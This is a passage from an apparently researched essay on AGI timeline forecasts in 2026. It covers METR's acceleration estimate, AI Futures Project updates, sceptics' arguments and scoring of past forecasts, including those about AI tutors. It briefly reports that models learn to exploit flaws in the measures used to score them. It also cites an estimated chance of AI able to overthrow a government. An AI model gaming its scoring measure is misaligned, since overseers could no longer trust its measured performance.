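Revenue is less subjective, but it can also mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

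The authors changed their dates for the Automated Coder twice between January and August 2026.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians also reflect evidence outside the model. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's horizons and new models that had kept up that pace. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

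The medians have wide uncertainty ranges. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### The November forecast

METR's Anthropic report was the biggest single reason the group moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's doubling with its guess about AI's share and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would raise the rate to 1.72 times the old one.

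They then tried several ways of forecasting from there.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
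| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on the same few sources: METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or reports from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, or its staff exaggerate, several of the dates will be too early.

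The February 2027 date needs particular caution. The authors' August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive. Filtering therefore keeps only a small, extreme fraction of the model's simulations. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later, because the remaining simulations grew more slowly than the typical simulation that matched only the November figure.

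Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation for why the model failed to predict the acceleration. In an analysis they called highly preliminary, they considered both wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure. One leading explanation is that AI coding systems just short of the Automated Coder level may already speed up research a great deal, while the model places most of that speedup later.

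AI's research taste may also have been better than the authors had assumed. In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Each point on Epoch AI's index also seems to have raised uplift by more than before, so a model that assumed a constant relationship would have underestimated uplift.

Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate could also be too high. At the bottom of its plausible range, Anthropic's progress would be 1.3 times the historical rate, and if AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24 times. That is within the range Greenblatt expected, and the speed-up the model has to account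 for would be much smaller.

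## Why do others expect a decade or longer?

Most people who expect AGI to take a decade or more accept that AI is improving quickly. They doubt that its skill at software and mathematics will carry over to everything else, or that progress can continue at this pace.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy made the best-known case for a decade. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he objected to talk of a "year of agents" and said agents would take a decade. He meant AI that an employer would hire as an intern or employee. He said no model was good enough for that yet, because models could not learn on the job, were poor at using a computer and had too many gaps in their thinking.

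A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Karpathy likened this knowledge to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. The text of the current conversation is more like working memory, which the model can use directly. Models lack a way to move knowledge from the conversation into the weights, so the weights are the same after a conversation as before it. An office worker who learns on Monday how the firm files its invoices still knows on Tuesday, and Karpathy suspects that people make this transfer during sleep. Developers can save notes and give them back to the model, as companion apps do, but notes are a poor substitute for what a person learns in six months at a job.

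He also thought that models relied too much on what they had memorised. He had just spent a month writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot like ChatGPT, and coding agents had been little use. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. This was partly why his timeline was longer, since AI research depends on code that nobody has written before.

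His other reason came from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. A truck drove itself on roads as early as 1986, and in about 2014 a Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto. In 2025 he still did not consider the problem solved. He called the work of getting from such early drives to a solved problem a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team added two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

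The nines matter because small failure rates add up over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and any failed step ruins it, an agent that is 99% reliable on each step finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. Going from 90% to 99.999% at Tesla's pace would take about seven to ten years. That is close to Karpathy's decade, but he said he based his estimate on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and that it "just feels like a decade".

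METR's data suggest faster progress than Tesla's. In the simplified version of METR's curve used earlier, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with even odds on eight-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of about 30 seconds, which fits Karpathy's complaint well. But each extra nine of reliability requires the same number of doublings of the horizon, a little over three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would take 13 or 14 months, compared with 20 to 30 at Tesla. This is only a rough guide, because METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the curve may not hold at 99.9%.

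Karpathy accepted that many jobs don't need such high reliability, because a failure does little harm. Tutoring is probably one of them, since a child can recover from one wrong explanation. In the first Eedi trial, only about one LearnLM message in 700 contained a factual error.

His complaint about coding agents went out of date within about two months, as described earlier. That doesn't establish a new date for AGI, though, and the gap in learning has lasted longer than the gap in coding. Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026) that models were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

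Karpathy's decade, counted from the interview, ends in October 2035. He sounded pessimistic because he was arguing with people who expected agents to work within a year, but his AGI forecast, taken literally, falls within the ten-year deadline.

### Erdil's odds

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more specifically with the AI Futures Project. In his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said the disagreement came down to whether one believes in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AI systems learn to use them far more efficiently. This produces better AI systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out. Ten years of progress might take six months.

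Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in such a loop. He gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies were close to fully automating AI research and would probably do so in 2027. He said faster research would then remove AI's remaining weaknesses, including the huge amounts of data it needs to learn anything, though he acknowledged that he was uncertain how much research would speed up.

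The two men therefore disagree about whether clever researchers can solve slow learning with the chips and data they already have. If they can, automated researchers should solve it quickly. But if the solution requires something from outside the laboratory, even a million automated researchers may have to wait for it.

Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. In 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, Patel interviewed them and titled the first part "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil also debated a colleague, Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* says Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, though the person who posted the summary had not heard the recording. The milestones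 differ, but moving from the mid-2050s to 2040 is a large change, and Erdil is still among the sceptics.

His current forecast also gives the ten-year claim a fair chance. He puts about 20% on AI better than any human expert before 2029 and 50% on full automation by 2040. Spreading the 30-point difference evenly over the 12 years from 2029 to 2040 adds 2.5 points a year, for a total of 40% by the end of 2036. Both milestones are harder to reach than AGI, so his probability for AGI by then may be higher.

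The forecast resembles that of the invented Forecaster B, with a real chance of a very early date and a long wait if that date passes. If there is no explosion by the end of 2028, the 20% chance of an early one drops to zero. The chance of full automation by 2040 then falls from 50% to about 38% (30 ÷ 80), assuming that an early explosion would have led to full automation.

### Where more speed stops helping

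People who doubt that AI will rapidly accelerate AI research usually argue that it speeds up only some parts of the work. If a research project needs five weeks for thinking and coding and another five for running experiments on the company's chips, it would still take five weeks even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly.

| AI speeds up thinking and coding by | The project takes | Overall speed-up |
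|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 weeks | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 5.5 weeks | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 5.05 weeks | 1.98 times |
| No limit | 5 weeks | 2 times |

The first doubling in speed saves two and a half weeks. Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times as fast saves less than half a week, and no AI, however fast, can more than double the speed of the project unless the experiments get faster too.

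However, researchers can substitute thinking for experiments. With more time to think, they can choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failures early. Cotra's formula allows for this by making progress depend on the square root of labour times computing power. With computing power fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the progress, and there is no upper limit. The table allows too little substitution, but the formula probably allows too much when labour far outgrows computing power, because some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and only a large experiment can show which.

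Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies this reasoning to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR did not rule out more computing power for experiments as a possible cause. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this very likely happened, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

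Tadepalli also distrusts the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, because it came from emoji responses to informal polls. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The 98% fits a simple rule in which output grows with the square root of headcount. Under that rule, a sevenfold speed-up is worth as much as 49 times as many researchers, so one in 49 working with the models could match the full staff working without them.

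When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount rather than go back from their best AI to an older model, GPT-5.2. By the same rule, AI that makes up for that loss speeds people up by the square root of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, this makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster.

This is a useful check on the larger numbers, but the OpenAI researchers were comparing two AI models. GPT-5.2 was already helpful, so their answer leaves out everything AI had contributed by then, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's plausible range, so either METR's central estimate is too high or Tadepalli's figures are too low.

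Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind by the spring of 2026, but its Gemini 4 models were competitive again by November. If better internal models were the main source of progress, the company should have stayed behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail in the models it keeps for itself.

A lack of data may slow progress more than a lack of chips. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but its report gives no evidence that even a very good automated researcher could build AI that beats experts at everything else. That might require data from other fields. For example, to find out which explanation of fractions works best, an AI would need children's test results from weeks later, and faster AI research wouldn't make those results arrive sooner.

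Patel answered this objection on 24 November with a study that he had paid for. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. However, the data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without expertise in any other subject, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too. The argument works well for text that already exists, but less well for teaching, where much of the relevant evidence has never been collected.

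Physical work is even slower to automate. Karpathy told Patel that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. A forecast of full automation has to allow time to develop robots that can do jobs such as repairing a boiler, whereas LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks. Tutoring doesn't need robots either, so part of the delay in a forecast such as Erdil's 2040 doesn't apply to tutoring.

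### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly institutions change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took a generation or more. Regulation and caution add further delay in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

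Narayanan defended this view against Kokotajlo in a June 2025 debate published as Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). Karpathy similarly expects AGI to blend into the economic growth of about 2% a year that has lasted for about 250 years. Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that this position was indefensible and partly denied the premise that AGI had arrived. Machines that can do nearly all intellectual work would add to the workforce in a way that electric motors never did.

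These arguments do not establish when AGI will exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mostly about deployment and its effects. Someone could accept all of it and still expect a laboratory to have AGI in 2028 and most schools to teach in 2036 much as they do now.

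AI companies adopt their own tools quickly, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not delay AGI itself. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Over a single summer, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Unlike a school district, these companies wrote the software, employ people who like it and need nobody's permission to use it.

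The argument is therefore mostly about whether people will get tutors and use them, and the Tennessee trial supports it on that point. Better AI may shorten the delay, but teachers will still need to reorganise lessons around the tutor, as factory owners had to reorganise their factories around the motor.

### Will current methods be enough?

Some researchers doubt that the present approach can reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the industry into large language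 models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

Those who expect a longer wait argue that language models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, while people can master something new from a few examples. In their view, more text and more chips extend the range of patterns a model learns but don't give it that ability. Karpathy thought these models still lacked much of what the brain has, and he was scathing about reinforcement learning, the main later addition to their training. If a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer, training strengthens every step in those three, including the wrong turns. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

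The survey question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so the result is easy to misuse. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030 if she thought someone would find the missing method by 2028. Besides scaling, developers constantly look for new methods, increasingly with the help of AI.

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against one form of the doubt, that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. According to Patel, an OpenAI system took only 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem mentioned earlier. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Many people who doubted language models in early 2025 would not have expected any successor to achieve this within two years.

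These results are weaker evidence on whether AI can work without a checkable goal. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer could confirm the long version even if no person understood it. That kind of check gives an AI a definite goal, and teaching has no equivalent.

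The survey is now weak evidence for a long wait, because researchers answered it before the strongest evidence on the question existed. The 76% may still be right on the narrow point that scaling alone was not enough.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel was one of the cautious people who shortened their forecasts considerably because of the events of autumn 2026. For a year and a half he had been one of the most prominent people arguing that AI can't replace workers until it can learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could do so as early as 2027.

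METR's report on Anthropic was one reason, but Patel gives more space to mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. Two years later it was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields help in both. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. Its central idea, attention, was already in use, and a friend who works in AI argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

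He also uses Ord's objection to argue the opposite. Mathematicians want understanding, which a long list of proofs only partly provides, whereas AI companies want models that perform better and will use a trick that nobody can explain. An AI that can test thousands of ideas against a clear measure but can't invent a new theory may therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

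Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that choosing the measure is most of the work. Developers have to turn a vague goal into something a computer can score, and models learn to exploit any flaw in the score. The flawed tutoring score described earlier is a small example. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements in AI tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also works well for generating images.

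That reply is convincing about AI research but less so about the step from there to "every field". Patel still believes that current models lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects automated researchers to supply them by making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He therefore thinks this bottleneck will last about a year, where he once expected most of a decade. If the missing abilities require data or experience that researchers can't generate, his earlier forecast would look better than his new one.

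Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on the direction but thinks that others have moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also complains that people should already have known much of the news, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

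### Slowing down on purpose

AGI would also take longer to arrive if companies or governments agreed to slow or pause frontier development, as Mowshowitz notes. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

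On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated delay is so short partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and presumably also because its rivals have not stopped.

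If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2029, companies and governments would have to delay it by seven years to make the ten-year claim false. That would probably require an international agreement that included the United States and China, and governments that could detect cheating. Even then, a pause on new frontier models would leave existing ones in use, and developers could keep building tutors and companions with them.

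## Whose earlier forecasts held up?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and the one attributed to Minsky in 1978, with AGI still decades away.

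Both men knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so expertise in building AI evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it. They had no measured trend, only a few impressive programs that could prove theorems or play draughts. Forecasters now have years of data on what AI can do, but someone who reasons from success in mathematics to success in every field is making roughly the same leap as Simon.

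The early misses don't show that present forecasts are wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, including one made in 2028 for 2029. People also remember these two forecasts because they missed so badly. Scoring a whole set of forecasts collected in advance is fairer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this in 2023 for the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers had dated 32 milestones. It judged that overall they had got the pace "just right".

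### Eighteen months of forecasts

Researchers and forecasters have done worse since then, mostly by expecting too little progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders expected developments slightly too early. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

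Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in the spring. Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems to be on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have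 overshot on revenue, since his median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of the year was $225 billion.

Todd says his forecasts were too slow because of two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains from low scores. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and three more doublings would take it to 32%.

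Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his results suit his own position, though he also faults his own forecasts. The misses also aren't independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, their forecasts of test scores, time horizons and revenue will all be too low, so Todd's cases are closer to one large surprise than to several.

However, the finding about superforecasters has appeared before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it most.

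People who followed AI closely could do much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most found the survey through an AI newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
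| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

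People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast next year's test scores about as well as those who expected it later, so a good record on those scores is little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe. Two people can agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI describes this kind of disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil.

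Bold public predictions give a different picture from Todd's. The blogger jessicata collects them every year and found that most of those about 2025 expected progress too soon. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. As jessicata admits, the list is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. Both findings can be true, because leaders can predict progress too early while panels predict it too late.

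### The mathematicians' problem

The largest miss was on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced a solution to it in September 2026, 21 months after the forecast.

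Some of the gap may come from what respondents imagined. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. That might not satisfy Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Still, how much the mathematicians helped cannot explain a gap of 28 years.

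LEAP's experts were forecasting an easier achievement and still thought it unlikely by 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

A 10% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens, because one in ten events given that probability should happen. Forecasters can still be compared by the ratio of the probabilities they gave, so someone who had said 50% would have done five times as well on this question as someone who said 10%. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

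One of the failed predictions on jessicata's list came close. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The forecast is a miss if scored only as right or wrong, but the event happened about nine months after the deadline and 28 years before the median researcher's date.

People who watched the field closely had little warning either. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the prize problems as just as far out of reach for AI as for humans, but it also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who thought more computing power could change this.

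### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most forecasts because it gave figures for particular months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in February that progress on its numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for a year after publication would happen after about 18 months.

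The pace varied a lot between measures. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. An AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade also depends on choices that Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make in grading. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while the average over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. They chose the lowest of the three as their headline figure, which makes the grade more credible.

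Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% in August. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they counted, because the August version left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Their least accurate numerical forecast was of how prominent AI would be in a survey of public concerns. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", to be very close. But the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, which in the scenario happens by mid-2026.

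The authors graded their own story, and an outsider might have been harsher. The grades also cover only the story's opening. Its central prediction, that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, can't be scored yet.

### What Gates and Khan expected of AI tutors

Bill Gates's best-known forecast about AI in schools was more modest than its reputation. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) reported that he expected this within 18 months. According to the transcript of his talk at a conference in San Diego in April 2023, Gates said that in the next 18 months AI would "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", and would then do more for mathematics. He also said that AI would become as good a tutor as any human, but he gave no date for that, saying only that it was "not that far" off.

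The technical part of the forecast was good. When Gates spoke, he thought AI could already give useful comments on an essay, but ChatGPT could not reliably multiply. He thought this was because it used the same amount of computation for every piece of text it produced, however hard the problem, and he expected developers to fix this over the next year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a month before the 18 months were up.

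Gates did not promise that children would learn more by then, and his doubts have held up at least as well as his predictions. He said AI would not immediately help with motivation. He had once assumed that unlimited practice would at least help persistent students, but only a very small percentage of students turned out to be persistent. The Tennessee trial later found much the same with Khanmigo.

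Bill Gates has since become gloomier. In August 2026 he wrote that AI could lead to "many people learning less" (Walsh, *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*, 2026). He cited a study that links heavier use of AI with weaker critical thinking, especially among the young. "The good stuff is moving a bit slowly," he told Axios (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). He still expects AI to free teachers to spend more time with small groups.

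Sal Khan made a much bigger claim in a 2023 TED talk. He said that education was "at the cusp" of probably its biggest positive transformation ever, and that this would come from giving every student on the planet an excellent AI tutor. He suggested that AI might eventually turn average students into outstanding ones, and cited Bloom's two-sigma study, which reported a gain of two standard deviations from tutoring. In the better of the two years in Tennessee, the gain was 0.084 standard deviations, about one twenty-fourth of what Bloom reported.

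Three years after the talk, Khan accepted that the revolution had not happened. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to him sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come to him for help, which most would not do. Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at an Indiana high school that was among the first to try it, has stopped using it in class. Her superintendent is more positive and values having a tool at home that won't simply give pupils the answers.

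In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed, saying that only the first version changed learning less than he had hoped. The models have become much better at mathematics, as he expected, but other advances are late. In May 2024 he and his son demonstrated a tutor that could watch a student draw and talk about the drawing, and he says this ability is only now starting to work outside a demonstration.

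His post is partly a sales pitch and ends by inviting school districts to ask for a demonstration. It cites rising mathematics scores in Newark, New Jersey, but gives no results for similar pupils who didn't use Khan Academy. The redesigned Khanmigo now gets data on which earlier skills a pupil has mastered, so it can offer to go over them again. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the redesign was due to reach all partner districts in the summer of 2026, so it is too new to have been tested in a year-long trial. Khan's prediction could still come true, but education was not on the cusp of it in 2023.

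### Were the effects late even where the technology was early?

Gates was about right on AI's abilities, but Khan predicted its effects on schools much too early. Perhaps people generally underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effects on society.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 forecasts and found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts, on matters such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI's effects, and most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

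The rule doesn't hold for economic output. Most of the forecasters in Todd's review expected no large effect on GDP by now, and there has been none, so they were neither early nor late. Even enthusiasts, however, underestimated AI companies' revenue. Both results are possible because that revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of American output, so the companies' sales can double in a year without changing GDP much.

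The accuracy of forecasts about jobs has varied by forecaster. A social media user on jessicata's list predicted in 2025 that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the loudest predictions, counts as misses Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they were right. Most underestimated the use of AI at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

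Schooling supports the rule best, but only if the effect in question is better learning. Cheating with AI took hold quickly. Chalkbeat cites a late-2025 survey in which most American teenagers said it was at least somewhat common at their schools. A student can start cheating right away with a free chatbot, while an AI tutor needs time in the school day and a teacher who wants to use it.

This suggests a narrower rule, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that forecasts predict an effect too early when it depends on institutions changing how they work. Companies' revenue and students' cheating both grew quickly because individuals and firms could decide for themselves to use AI.

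The rule rests on very few cases, though. The schooling forecasts come from only two people, both of whom had Khanmigo in mind, and the failed predictions about jobs come from lists of people who attracted attention by being bold. A different half-dozen forecasts could easily show the opposite pattern.

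## What evidence would tell a short timeline from a long one?

People who give very different dates for AGI have predicted the next year's AI test scores about equally well, so a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't settle which date to believe. A more useful sign would be something that people who expect AGI soon think is likely and people who expect it late think is unlikely.

### Weighing one observation

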